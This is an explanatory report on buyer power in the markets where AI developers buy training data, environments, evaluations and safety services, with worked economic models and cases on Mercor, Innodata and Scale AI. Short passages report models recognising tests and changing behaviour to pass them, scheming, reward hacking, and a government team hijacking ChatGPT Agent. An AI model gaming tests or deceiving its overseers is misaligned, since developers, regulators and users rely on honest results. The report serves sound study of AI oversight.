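# Buyer power in the markets for AI evaluation, data and safety services

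## What AI developers buy from outside, and who depends on the result

Frontier AI developers, of which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI are among the best known, build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They train and test models with their own staff, but they also use outside suppliers for expert-written training material, tests of what a new model can do, and specialised safety work such as looking for security holes in a product. The suppliers range from venture-backed start-ups and consultancies to small non-profit research groups, and their most important customers are the same few developers.

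When a market has many sellers and few buyers, the buyers can often push down prices or dictate terms, which affects how much the sellers produce and how good it is. AI services add a complication, because a developer that hires an outsider to test its model for dangerous capabilities is both the customer and the party being examined. Most of the people who need an honest answer have no part in the contract.

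### Three groups of services

Human data is material that people make for training or testing a model, such as labels, rankings, written answers and grading rubrics. In a common task, an expert reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training then shifts the model towards answers like it. Mercor, an American company that began in 2023 with a recruiting tool, finds experts for this work. 茄子 (2026), in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿*, describes lawyers, doctors, writers and researchers with doctorates who grade model answers through Mercor to improve a model's accuracy and reasoning in their fields. Specialists in internet memes train xAI's chatbot Grok, according to Минфин's *Стартап Mercor платит более $1 млн в день экспертам в различных областях* (2026), which summarises reporting by Business Insider. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind buy from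 Mercor, which earns most of its revenue from model developers. Scale AI, Surge AI and Handshake AI sell competing services.

The same suppliers have begun to sell training environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic scoring. For instance, a model might have to file an expense claim in a mock-up of an office program. A script checks whether the claim went through, and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Some researchers think that environments could replace human feedback in certain settings, as 茄子 notes. In July 2026, Mercor announced that it was buying Deeptune, a start-up that designs them. An environment's quality depends largely on the scoring script. If the script gives full marks for a claim with the wrong amount, the model learns to file wrong amounts.

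Evaluations make up another group. The evaluator typically gives the model a series of questions or scenarios and analyses the responses, to learn what the model can do or to catch it behaving badly. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' knowledge of biology, recently examined OpenAI's Astra before its public release. OpenAI had agreed to five business days; SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment and in the end got four. Such a test helps determine whether the model could help someone build a biological weapon. If it could, the developer may make the public version refuse certain requests. METR, another non-profit, measures among other things how long a task a model can complete on its own, and Apollo Research looks for scheming, meaning covert behaviour against the developer's intentions.

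"Buy" is a loose word for some of these arrangements. OpenAI states in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) that it offers all its outside assessors compensation, which can be money or free use of its models, and that some decline it. Paid or not, evaluators of an unreleased model need access to it, and for biology and cybersecurity tests this has included versions without the usual safeguards. The developer gives access in exchange for findings, and the two sides must negotiate the terms even when the evaluator is unpaid.

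Safety services help a developer find faults in its models and products, or judge whether its safeguards work. Goodfire, an interpretability company, studies the computations inside a model as well as its outputs. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, an announcement of 16 November 2026, names Goodfire, Apollo Research, METR and Transluce as the four outside organisations whose staff will work within OpenAI. Goodfire's researchers will use their own software to monitor training runs and track down unintended behaviour. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, remarked in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) that this closely resembles ordinary contract work. METR has stress-tested OpenAI's monitors, the systems meant to detect when a model misbehaves.

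Governments also do some of this work, but they do not sell it. In July 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer for the user, by attacking it. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the team found two new vulnerabilities. Combined with a trick that hijacks the agent, they let an attacker take over the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time.

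### Few buyers, and quality that is hard to see

Buyer power is a purchaser's ability to get lower prices or better terms than it could if its suppliers had many alternative customers. A market with one buyer is called a monopsony, and a market with a few buyers is called an oligopsony. The trade in expert data for frontier models looks like an oligopsony. That alone does not prove that the buyers have much power, since a supplier with a rare skill can also choose its customers. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作*, citing The Information, reports that OpenAI had discussed acquiring Goodfire, and that Goodfire's managers thought they could do better in the long run by staying independent and selling to several developers.

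Evaluators seem to be in a weaker position. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the non-profit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and "can almost dictate terms". He was referring to terms such as the time allowed for a test, which buyer power covers as well as price. Evaluators' position is also weak for a structural reason, since only one company can give them access to a given unreleased model. An evaluator that dislikes OpenAI's conditions can test an Anthropic model instead, but that test would not evaluate OpenAI's model.

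A credence good is a service whose quality the recipient cannot judge well even after receiving it. Car repair is the textbook case, because the owner can see that the car runs again but not whether it needed the new part. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (Dave, Truong and colleagues, 2026) applies the term to benchmark scores, the published results of standard tests, because consumers use them as proxies for capabilities they cannot assess directly. Safety findings are even harder to check, because if an evaluator misses a dangerous capability, nothing visible happens until somebody exploits it, which may take years or never happen.

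Even experts find it hard to judge what evaluation results show. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies the risk of losing control of AI systems, told NPR that it is difficult to ensure that results mean much outside the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. Mallen still considers some of the findings strong evidence, but a government office or insurer that receives one careful evaluation report and one hasty one may have no practical way to tell them apart.

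Training data is a milder case because the developer can partly check what it bought. It cannot inspect every label, but it can train a model on the data and measure whether the model improves.

### The buyer who uses the service and the buyer who is its subject

Suppose a developer pays physicians to grade its model's answers about drug interactions. If a tenth of the grades are wrong, the model learns to give wrong answers, engineers lose weeks looking for the cause, and hospitals that tried the product complain. Nobody at the developer gains from overestimating the quality of the grades, so an accurate check is worth more to it than a flattering one. It therefore has a reason to pay for duplicate grading and for spot checks by senior doctors, though it may skimp on these checks to save money or design them badly.

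Suppose the same developer, shortly before a launch, asks an outside group whether the model could help an amateur produce a pathogen. If the answer is no, the launch goes ahead on schedule and the result goes into the system card, the report that often accompanies a new model. If the answer is yes, the developer has to add safeguards or postpone the release, and journalists, regulators and rivals may read why. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) lists several reasons for a developer to want the truth: outside scrutiny can catch a problem before it becomes a costly incident, reassure business customers and public agencies, and perhaps provide evidence in court. But the paper also describes how a developer decides whether its own system is too risky to release while competing on capability, speed and market position, which puts pressure on internal safety teams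 to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early.

Developers therefore have mixed motives, even when they act in good faith. OpenAI states that it never makes payment contingent on the results of an assessment. This policy is useful because it removes the crudest way a developer's preference could influence a finding, but the developer still prefers one result to the other. If a lenient test lets a dangerous model through, the developer saves time immediately, while much of the harm comes later and affects other people.

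The quality of an evaluation matters to people other than the developer that buys it. Brundage and colleagues name users, insurers, investors and policymakers as outsiders who cannot see how a developer builds and safeguards its systems. Some insurers exclude AI-related harm from their policies because they lack the data to price it, and an audit could supply part of that data. A company that builds its own product on a frontier model inherits the model's faults. According to Dave and colleagues, regulators cannot observe a model's capabilities directly and instead act on public signals, incident reports and media coverage. None of these parties chose the evaluator or set its deadline. A poor evaluation also hurts careful developers, because a less careful rival can then make the same safety claims at lower cost.

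A developer can be either kind of buyer for the same service, so the distinction does not match the three groups of services. Mercor sells both evaluation and training material, and *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy*, by its chief executive, Foody (2026), presents both as products of one network of experts. A developer that buys a set of hard legal questions to find and fix its model's failures is a user of that evaluation and wants it to be harsh. If the developer publishes the score as proof of quality, it becomes the subject of the evaluation. CAISI's attack on ChatGPT Agent was useful to OpenAI in the first way, because a company would much rather learn of a vulnerability from a friendly tester than from a criminal.

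OpenAI's four embedded assessors (outside evaluators whose staff work inside the developer with access to some internal systems) were announced together, but their work is for different audiences. The programme's stated public purpose is to give people "a clearer view" of how AI companies evaluate and manage risks, as quoted in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that the "primary audience" for Goodfire's work is OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish some findings. Apollo Research and Transluce are to write reports about OpenAI for the public.

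A developer that buys data wants accurate checks, but for its own purposes, which may differ from its customers'. Dave and colleagues built a simulation in which AI companies learn from their successive scores which skills the benchmarks reward. When the benchmarks give more weight to reasoning and coding than consumers do, companies that follow the scores invest in a different mix of skills from the one consumers need. The researchers present this as a source of hypotheses and do not claim to have measured real firms. Still, a developer could plausibly insist on excellent data for raising a published score that matters little to the model's users.

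### Evaluation and audit

An evaluation is a test of a model, while an audit is an examination of a company's claims and practices. Brundage and colleagues define these terms slightly differently and add two more. For them, verification means confirming whether a specific claim is true, such as a figure for the computing power used in training. Evaluation means measuring or analysing the properties of AI systems and of the organisations that run them. Assessment covers both verification and evaluation. An audit is a systematic, evidence-based assessment in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, to provide assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the relevant standards.

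In the Astra case, SecureBio's task was to find out what the model could do in biology. An auditor would instead want to know whether OpenAI's statements about its biological safeguards are true, whether the same safeguards cover the versions that employees use internally, and whether the people who approved the release followed the company's own policy. A model could do well on every outside test while its owner leaves the model's files open to theft. Brundage and colleagues call it an abstraction error to examine one component in isolation and draw a conclusion about the whole organisation.

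Much current work falls between the two. Before releasing gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download and modify, OpenAI tested whether a malicious actor could retrain it into something dangerous. Its own staff ran the experiments, which needed infrastructure that few outsiders have. Outside assessors reviewed the methods and results over several weeks but did not repeat the experiments. According to OpenAI, their comments changed the final procedure, and the company recorded which recommendations it adopted and why it rejected the rest. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a similar six-week pilot, in which Transluce's staff will examine whether OpenAI's internal evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (scoring well on a task without doing what the task was meant to achieve).

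Neither exercise comes close to an audit of a whole company. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance and place the best current practice at the lowest. At the highest, an auditor could rule out that the company had deceived it on anything important. They judge the top two levels infeasible for now. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI governance research institute GovAI, explains why outsiders want to move towards such audits. Third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, but part of the risk depends on how developers use and govern their models internally.

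Evaluators become more dependent on the developer when they move from testing its released models to auditing the company itself. Anyone with an account can test a released model, but an auditor needs documents, interviews with staff and access to internal systems. Without a legal power to demand these, the auditor gets only what the company agrees to give.

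## How a small number of buyers affects price, quantity and quality

A large buyer can get a service for less than it is worth in two ways. It can buy less than it otherwise would, which lowers the going rate, or it can negotiate a lower price by threatening to go elsewhere, without buying less. *Purchasing Power and Buyers' Cartels* (May and Lee, 2022), a background note for the OECD's competition committee, calls the first monopsony power and the second bargaining power. AI developers may have both. Monopsony theory fits an hourly rate that a company offers to thousands of experts, while bargaining power is relevant when a developer negotiates a fee and deadline with one evaluator.

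### One buyer

Suppose a single developer buys L hours of expert grading at a rate of w per hour, and every hour is worth v to it. The experts who find w attractive have already signed up, so the developer has to raise the rate to attract more. If it pays everyone the same rate, the increase also goes to the people who were already working for less. One more hour therefore costs the developer more than w:

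marginal cost = w + L × dw/dL

Here dw/dL is the increase in the rate that it takes to attract one more hour, and the developer pays that increase on all L hours. The supply elasticity ε is the percentage change in the quantity supplied when the price rises by one per cent. By that definition, L × dw/dL equals w/ε. The developer stops buying when an extra hour costs as much as it is worth:

v = w + w/ε, and therefore (v − w)/w = 1/ε

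The left-hand side is the markdown, the gap between a unit's value to the buyer and the price paid, as a share of that price. The markdown is 25 per cent when the elasticity is 4 and 100 per cent when it is 1, in which case the buyer pays 75 for an hour of work worth 150. *Monopsony power in the labor market*, a review chapter on employers, prefers this definition because it gives the percentage by which pay would rise if the employers' power disappeared.

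In an example with invented numbers, each unit is worth 150 and suppliers offer L units at a price of w = 50 + L. If many buyers compete, none can lower the price by buying less, and they bid it up to 150, where suppliers offer 100 units. A single buyer spends (50 + L) × L in total, so its marginal cost is 50 + 2L. It buys 50 units, where marginal cost equals 150, and pays 100 for each. The elasticity at that point is 100/50 = 2, so the formula gives a markdown of one half, which matches (150 − 100)/100.

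The suppliers' gain, measured above the lowest prices they would have accepted, falls by 3,750, from 5,000 to 1,250. The single buyer gains 2,500 of this, or 50 on each of the 50 units it buys. The other 1,250 is lost because the buyer keeps the price down by not buying another 50 units that suppliers would have sold for less than 150.

A low elasticity of supply leads to a large markdown, but not necessarily to a large fall in quantity. If the elasticity were 0.25 at every price, a single buyer would pay 30 for a unit worth 150 and still buy about two thirds of the competitive quantity. If it were 4, the buyer would pay 120 and buy about 41 per cent. Suppliers without good alternatives lose mainly through the lower price. When suppliers have good alternatives, pay stays closer to what the work is worth, but more of the work goes undone. Researchers have estimated the elasticity for online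 labour platforms, and those estimates could replace guesses for some kinds of data work.

The derivation assumes that the buyer pays every supplier the same price, and the result changes if the buyer can pay them different prices. A buyer that paid each supplier its minimum would buy all 100 units for 10,000. No output would be lost, but the buyer would keep the entire gain of 5,000. May and Lee make a similar point about all-or-nothing offers, in which the buyer names a price and a quantity and threatens to buy nothing if the supplier refuses. Such offers need a credible threat, and they may work only for a while if the price does not cover the supplier's long-run costs.

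A price floor can raise the quantity bought as well as the price. *Monopsony in American Labor Markets* explains that under a modest floor, the buyer must take the price as given and can no longer lower it by buying less. In the example, a minimum price of 120 would lead the single buyer to take 70 units instead of 50, since suppliers offer 70 at that price and each is worth 150 to the buyer. A floor of 160 would end the trade because it exceeds that value.

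### A few buyers

With several buyers, each one bears only part of the price increase that its own purchases cause. A buyer that takes q of the L units pays the increase on its own q units, and its rivals pay it on the rest. If each buyer takes its rivals' purchases as given, its marginal cost is w + q × dw/dL, which equals w × (1 + s/ε), where s = q/L is its share of all purchases. Setting this equal to v gives

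(v − w)/w = s/ε

With two equal buyers in the example, each buyer's marginal cost is 50 + L + q, which equals 50 + 3q because L = 2q. It reaches 150 when each buys 33.3 units. With four equal buyers, marginal cost is 50 + 5q and reaches 150 when each buys 20 units.

| Equal buyers (invented numbers) | Units bought | Price | Elasticity at that price | s/ε | (150 − w)/w | Value lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
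| One | 50 | 100 | 2 | 50% | 50% | 1,250 |
| Two | 66.7 | 116.7 | 1.75 | 28.6% | 28.6% | 556 |
| Four | 80 | 130 | 1.625 | 15.4% | 15.4% | 200 |
| Many | 100 | 150 | 1.5 | 0% | 0% | 0 |

Adding a second buyer recovers more than half of the lost value, so a handful of developers competing for the same experts would do much less damage than a single buyer. They would do more damage if they coordinated. Two buyers acting together would return to 50 units at a price of 100 and gain 2,500 between them, compared with 2,222 when they compete. May and Lee cite an estimate that the median buyers' cartel, among those whose effect researchers have measured, underpaid by 19.7 per cent. They list few buyers, a uniform product and inelastic supply among the conditions that help such a cartel hold together.

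The number of buyers in a market depends on where else suppliers could sell, not only on how many AI developers there are. To define a purchasing market, competition authorities can ask whether a sole buyer could profitably make a small but lasting cut in the price it pays, or whether too many suppliers would leave. A doctor who grades model answers can go back to seeing patients, so hospitals belong to the market for that doctor's time, and four AI developers might hold a small share of it. Someone whose main skill is writing scoring scripts for training environments has fewer alternative buyers.

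Each buyer can also have some power in a market with many buyers. *Monopsony Makes it Big*, a review of the recent literature, lists search frictions and differences in workers' preferences alongside concentration as sources of employers' power. For example, a physician who likes grading answers at home in the evening may accept a pay cut rather than look for another platform. The review also warns against inferring the elasticity from an observed markdown, or the markdown from an elasticity, because firms set pay in different ways. The formula predicts what a buyer with a single posted rate would do, but many contracts for AI services don't use a single posted rate.

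Competition in the market where the buyer sells determines whether its customers suffer. If rivals can replace the output that a monopsonist cuts, prices there hardly change. If the buyer also has power over its own customers, those customers pay more even though the buyer pays its suppliers less. May and Lee describe research finding that a cartel of American meatpackers in the early twentieth century raised meat prices and lowered volumes, which harmed consumers but harmed farmers substantially more.

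### Negotiated terms

An evaluator and a developer negotiating a single project have no market rate to guide them. The price they agree on depends on each side's outside option, meaning what it would have if the talks failed. Suppose an assessment is worth 150 to the developer and costs the evaluator 50, so a deal creates a gain of 100. If neither side has an alternative and both are equally patient, they split the gain equally and the price is 100.

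Now suppose the developer has an alternative, such as a rival evaluator or its own staff, that would give it a net benefit of 70. It will not accept less than 70 from the evaluator, so the evaluator can get at most 30 and the price cannot exceed 80. In one family of bargaining models, the developer gets exactly 70 and the price is 80. In another, the two sides also split the remaining 30, and the price falls to 65. If the alternative is worth only 30, the price in the second family still falls, to 85. In the first family it stays at 100, because the developer was already getting 50 and its threat to leave would not be credible. Economists call the first family's result the outside-option principle.

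May and Lee point out that suppliers whose costs vary little with output are especially exposed, since losing a sale saves them almost nothing. An evaluator with salaried staff faces this problem when a developer postpones access. Bargaining power can also affect terms other than price. Several competition authorities found that grocery chains made their suppliers bear risks, such as wasted stock, that the chains were better placed to control. Other chains refused to honour agreed orders or demanded discounts after the fact. An evaluator bears a similar burden when it gets less access than agreed, as when SecureBio got four days with OpenAI's Astra instead of five.

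### Hold-up

A supplier's bargaining position may get worse once it has invested in serving one customer. For example, a start-up might build a training environment around one developer's internal tools. The environment costs 80 to build and 20 to deliver, and it is worth 150 to that developer but only 30 to anyone else. It is worth building, because 150 exceeds the total cost of 100. Once the start-up has spent the 80, however, that spending no longer affects the lowest price it will accept. If the talks fail, it can sell elsewhere for 30 and keep 10 after delivery. A deal with the developer creates 130 after delivery. If each side gets what it would have had without a deal plus half of the remaining 120, the price is 90, which is 10 less than the start-up's total cost. A start-up that foresees this won't build the environment, even though the developer would take only an equal share of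 the gain.

Economists use the term hold-up for cases where a buyer renegotiates terms after a supplier has made an investment that is of little use to other customers. The literature goes back to Oliver Williamson's 1979 work and to *Vertical Integration, Appropriable Rents, and the Competitive Contracting Process* (Klein, Crawford and Alchian, 1978), which examined the risk that a partner behaves opportunistically once the contract is in force. The supplier risks losing its quasi-rent, the part of its income above the costs it could still avoid. The supplier needs this income to recover what it has already spent, even though it looks like profit, and a buyer that keeps taking it will eventually drive the supplier out of the market.

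An enforceable long-term contract can protect the supplier if the work can be described well enough in advance. Klein and colleagues argue that, as investments become more specialised, the cost of contracting tends to rise faster than the cost of common ownership, so firms merge. A data supplier or an interpretability company can merge with its buyer, as Goodfire would have done if its reported acquisition talks with OpenAI had succeeded. Merging does not suit an evaluator whose value to outsiders lies in its independence. If such an evaluator adapts its software and staff to one developer's internal systems, as embedded assessors may have to, it risks hold-up and cannot use a merger to protect itself.

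### Powerful buyers as a check on suppliers

In *American Capitalism* (1952), John Kenneth Galbraith named the more favourable view of large buyers "countervailing power". He argued that strong sellers tend to give rise to strong buyers, who restrain them. A supermarket chain that faces a single large soap maker can get a lower price by threatening to stop stocking its soap. Unlike a monopsonist, the chain doesn't need to buy less to lower the price. May and Lee add that consumers are more likely to benefit when the discount applies to each extra unit than when it reduces a fixed fee, because only the cost of an extra unit directly affects the price the chain sets.

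The argument applies only to suppliers that charge well above their costs. An intermediary that charges developers far more than it pays experts would fit, and a laboratory with a rare skill might. A small non-profit evaluator that barely covers its salaries would not, so a customer that bargained harder could lower its price only by reducing the work.

Competition policy distinguishes monopsony power from bargaining power. May and Lee consider monopsony power harmful under most standards that authorities apply, because some worthwhile units are not produced, but they find that bargaining power can be good or bad depending on the case. Individual strong buyers rarely violate ordinary competition law, although several jurisdictions have special rules, particularly for retail. Many authorities mainly consider whether consumers are harmed. A cheaper, shallower safety evaluation might not count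 as harm under that test, because the chatbot's price would not rise.

### What happens to investment

*Buyer Power and Quality Improvements* (Battigalli, Fumagalli and Polo, 2007) formally models the concern about quality. A single producer first invests in product quality, which no contract can specify. Two retailers then make take-it-or-leave-it offers. In the equilibrium the paper selects, each retailer receives its marginal contribution, the amount by which total profit would fall without it, and the producer keeps the rest.

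Suppose the two retailers together generate a profit of 100, and either one alone would generate 70. Each retailer adds 30 and earns that amount, leaving the producer with 40. If shoppers see the shops as interchangeable, one shop alone can generate the full 100, so neither retailer adds anything and the producer keeps all the profit, even though the retailers make the offers. If the shops serve separate towns and each unit costs the same to produce, each retailer adds 50 and the producer gets nothing. Because the producer pays the whole cost of better quality but receives only a share of the extra profit, it invests less than would be best for the three firms together. Quality falls as the producer's share shrinks. The retailers' power can even reduce their own profits, because they receive a larger share of a smaller total.

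The producer also keeps more if each additional unit costs more to make than the last, because the retailers then compete for limited capacity.

The model's predictions for AI differ between data and evaluation. Developers that sell similar chatbots to the same customers resemble the two interchangeable shops, which favours a data supplier that can sell to any of them. For an evaluator, developers are more like shops in separate towns, because a test of Anthropic's model does not replace a test of OpenAI's. An evaluator with few staff and a full schedule would regain some bargaining power, because developers would compete for its time.

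Inderst and Wey (2010), in *Countervailing Power and Dynamic Efficiency*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion. Their buyers can switch to another source, for instance by making the product themselves, at a fixed cost. A large buyer spreads that cost over more units, so its alternative is better and it pays less. Their main model follows the outside-option principle, and the earlier bargaining example shows why this can strengthen the supplier's incentive to improve its product. A buyer without a useful alternative splits the gain of 100 equally with the supplier. If the supplier makes an improvement that raises the gain to 120, its share rises from 50 to 60, so it keeps half of the added 20. A large buyer with an alternative worth 70 leaves the supplier only 30. After the same improvement, the buyer still gets 70 and the supplier gets 50. The supplier earns less from this buyer than from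 the one without an alternative, but it keeps the entire 20.

When a supplier improves its product, it also strengthens the competitors that still buy from it, so a buyer that left would do worse and its threat to leave is weaker. This hurts large buyers disproportionately, so the supplier has more reason to invest when it sells to a few large buyers than when it sells to many small ones. Inderst and Wey derive these results for cost reductions and extend them to quality under simpler assumptions about demand. The effect through rivals disappears if a merger leaves only one seller in the final market. The incentive to invest can also become stronger than is good for society.

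In both models the contract cannot specify the investment. The results differ because the buyer's share is set differently. In Battigalli and colleagues' model, buyers take a percentage of every improvement. In Inderst and Wey's main model, a large buyer takes an amount set by its alternative, so the supplier keeps whatever it adds beyond that. A developer that could bring data work in-house at a known cost is closer to the large buyer in Inderst and Wey's model. A developer that has no substitute for a supplier, but that the supplier cannot do without, is closer to the buyers in Battigalli and colleagues' model.

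Inderst and Wey acknowledge that their result applies only to the next improvement by a supplier that stays in business. A supplier decides whether to launch a product or leave the market based on its total profit, which a powerful buyer reduces. If the supplier in the example needs 40 a year to stay open, it survives on 50 and closes on 30, regardless of what it might have gained from improving.

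The evidence is thin, but it seems to fit this distinction. In *Buyer Power and Suppliers' Incentives to Innovate* (2012), Köhler and Rammer used 1,129 observations from German manufacturing and services. They found that firms facing powerful buyers were less likely to invest in research and development at all, though price competition among the buyers softened this effect. They found no direct effect on how much a firm invested, but weak evidence that suppliers of powerful buyers spent less where those buyers competed on technology, as AI developers do. Inderst and Wey report that a competition inquiry into British groceries found strong evidence of buyer power linked to size, but no support for the view that it had weakened suppliers' investment. Neither case involves a product as hard to judge as a safety evaluation.

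In these models, "quality" means whatever makes the product worth more to its buyers, so a supplier that tries harder to keep a large customer will improve what that customer values. For training data, that is mostly accuracy. A developer that needs an evaluation before a launch may value speed and a narrow scope, and a more thorough test could make the deal less attractive to it. Competition for the contract could then lead evaluators to test less thoroughly, though how often inspectors give in to such pressure is an empirical question.

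### When a buyer can demand quality

A large buyer can set a quality standard, check deliveries and stop buying if they fall short. *Quality Distortions in Vertical Relations* (Baake and von Schlippenbach, 2011) studies two firms that trade repeatedly under contracts that include quality, when the actual quality is not fully visible to both. The contracts work better when both firms have poor alternatives, because each then has more to lose if the relationship ends. Buyer power that comes from the supplier's lack of other customers can therefore make these contracts work better. By the same logic, a buyer that can easily replace its supplier has less control over quality than it might expect, because the supplier has less future business to protect.

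Repeated dealing can also solve the hold-up problem. Battigalli and colleagues extend their model to a producer that chooses its quality and then negotiates with the same retailers, repeatedly. If the firms value next period's profit at more than half of this period's, then in some equilibria the retailers leave the producer enough profit to make the best quality worthwhile. They can do this by tying its share of the profit to the quality it chose. The retailers must be able to see that quality and must take less than they could in any single round.

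Chambolle and Villas-Boas (2015) show that competing retailers may choose different suppliers to improve their bargaining position, even if consumers get a worse product. An AI developer might likewise give work to a weaker data supplier to avoid depending on the best one.

A developer that buys training data can often demand quality because it buys repeatedly and can spread the cost of a good checking system over a large volume. When it buys an evaluation to reassure the public, it can use the same power over the supplier to get either a thorough test or a quick and narrow one.

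## The market for human data and training environments

A developer's bargaining power over a data supplier depends partly on how much of the supplier's revenue comes from the developer. The most reliable evidence comes from listed companies, because American accounting rules require them to disclose any customer that provides 10% or more of revenue, though they don't have to name it. Many of the largest data suppliers are private, and figures about them come from journalists, investors and the suppliers themselves.

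### How much suppliers depend on one customer

Innodata is a listed American company that prepares data for training AI models. Its *Segments Disclosure* shows that one customer provided about 58 per cent of its revenue in 2025, up from 48 per cent in 2024.

A customer can also change its orders without leaving. On the *INOD Q4 2025 Earnings Call*, Innodata's management said that several post-training projects for its largest customer, which had brought in about $20 million a year, had ended within one quarter. In post-training, a developer refines a model that has already learned from large amounts of text. New post-training projects and larger projects for the earlier training stage more than made up for the loss. Innodata kept the customer but had to change what it sold, presumably at its own expense.

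In early 2024 Google ended its contract with Appen, an Australian data supplier that had relied on Google for about 30 per cent of its revenue. Appen also sells to Chinese developers, according to Palazzolo's *The Data Labeling Company Serving Chinese Model Builders*. She considers data suppliers important but not indispensable, and notes that their customers have sometimes cut spending.

These percentages measure how much a supplier depends on a customer, not the customer's share of the market. Suppose a supplier has revenue of 100, of which 60 comes from a developer that spends 1,000 on data in total. If the contract ended, the supplier would lose 60 per cent of its revenue, while the developer would have to replace 6 per cent of its purchases. That imbalance helps the developer negotiate prices. The markdown in the oligopsony formula depends instead on the developer's share of all suppliers'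 sales, which could be small even in this example.

### Mercor's revenue

Mercor publishes no audited accounts, but The Information saw financial documents that put its gross revenue at $614 million in the first half of 2026, 70 per cent more than in the whole of 2025. About 91 per cent came from makers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run, and the remaining $55 million or so came from other customers. Mercor has told potential investors that its top customers include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as two newer developers, Reflection AI and Thinking Machines Lab.

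The 91 per cent covers a whole group of customers, so it can't be compared directly with Innodata's 58 per cent. If five equal customers made up the group, each would provide about 18 per cent of Mercor's revenue, and Mercor could probably survive losing one. If a single developer provided half of Mercor's revenue, Mercor would be almost as exposed as Innodata. Julia Hornstein of The Information, who co-reported the figures, wrote that the concentration puts Mercor at risk if any of the big AI companies switches to a rival.

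*Mercor eyes a $20bn valuation and buys Deeptune* (Dina, 2026) reports that Mercor lost Meta's business because of a data breach in the spring of 2026. In July, Mercor still told investors that it could raise money at a valuation of $20 billion, twice its valuation in October 2025. Either Meta had been a fairly small customer or demand from other customers was growing fast enough to make up for the loss.

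Gross revenue overstates the size of a business like Mercor's because it includes money that passes through to the experts. If contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of what developers pay, Mercor keeps between $184 million and $246 million of the $614 million, and must still pay its own staff from that. Suppliers are also hard to compare when they count revenue differently. A marketplace that counts only its commission might report revenue of $35 on work for which a competitor that counts the full payment reports $100.

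If developers negotiated a 10 per cent discount and Mercor left the experts' pay unchanged, Mercor would lose $61 million, between a quarter and a third of what it keeps under those assumptions. An intermediary in that position has a strong reason to respond to a discount by paying the experts less.

Mercor has grown quickly since then. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* quotes its chief executive, Brendan Foody, as claiming in November 2026 that gross sales were $250 million in the latest month, or $3 billion a year at that rate, and that Mercor had more than 100 customers, over twice as many as a year earlier. CNA's *AI training startup Mercor valued at $20 billion in latest funding round* (2026) confirms that Mercor raised $750 million. The $20 billion valuation is less than seven times annualised gross sales, but it would be 17 to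 22 times what Mercor keeps if contractors receive 60 to 70 per cent of those sales.

The number of customers is a poor measure of concentration. If the 50 or more new customers are each trying out a single project, the large developers could still provide nine tenths of the revenue. Foody lists large technology companies, developers of open models, makers of AI applications and Fortune 500 firms as new users of Mercor's services, but does not break down their spending.

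### Meta's stake in Scale AI

In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 per cent of Scale AI, then the best-known data supplier in the United States. Scale's founder and chief executive, Alexandr Wang, left to lead Meta's new Superintelligence Labs. Meta competed with Scale's other large customers, and it now owned nearly half of a company that knew what they were ordering.

Scale's customers reacted within days of the deal. On 13 June, Reuters reported that Google, Scale's largest customer, planned to leave. In *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, Buteau links this to rivals' fears of strategic and technical leaks. By 19 June, OpenAI had stopped using Scale because of the conflict of interest, according to TBPN Digest's *Bootstrapped Surge AI quietly surpassed Scale AI* (2025). About a month after the deal, Scale reportedly laid off 14 per cent of its workforce. Dataconomy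 later wrote that Scale had lost key contracts with Google and OpenAI.

An order for training data can reveal much about a developer's plans. If a developer asks for thousands of tasks about insurance claims, a competitor who sees the order learns where the current model is weak and what the next product may do. The grading rubrics also show what the developer considers a good answer. According to *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026), several developers mostly stopped contracting with Scale because they did not want Meta to have access to the data they demanded most. Because they could buy elsewhere, they didn't need proof of a leak before leaving.

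Surge AI was the clearest beneficiary. Edwin Chen, a former engineer at Google and Meta, founded it in 2020 without outside investors. SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Surge had passed $1 billion in annual revenue, was said to be profitable, and had reportedly won a number of Scale's customers. Surge could offer them a supplier with no competing developer among its owners, which Scale no longer could. Buteau calls such neutrality "part of the product".

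The hold-up argument for merging with a supplier applies poorly to Scale, because much of Scale's value came from serving several competitors at once. Once Meta owned a large stake, Scale's experts and software were worth less to everyone else. Meta may still have made a good deal, since it also hired Wang and part of his team. Scale's owners received their money before the customers left, but the employees who lost their jobs had no similar protection.

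Published figures for Scale's revenue before the deal differ. SiliconANGLE gives sales of $870 million for 2024, while Kourabi and Patel, drawing partly on the research firm Sacra, put them above $1.4 billion. The difference affects how badly the episode seems to have damaged the company. Mint's *Scale AI layoffs* cites a Forbes projection that Scale's revenue will pass $1 billion in 2026, which would exceed SiliconANGLE's figure for 2024 but could still be well below the higher one.

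Scale now builds more custom AI systems for businesses and government agencies, and it recently signed contracts with the American hospital group Mayo Clinic and the law firm Simpson Thacher. In 2026 it cut dozens of jobs in the team that produces data for leading AI developers, though it says it continues to invest in that business. Inc. Russia reports that almost half of Scale's new training-data projects involved environments by February 2026.

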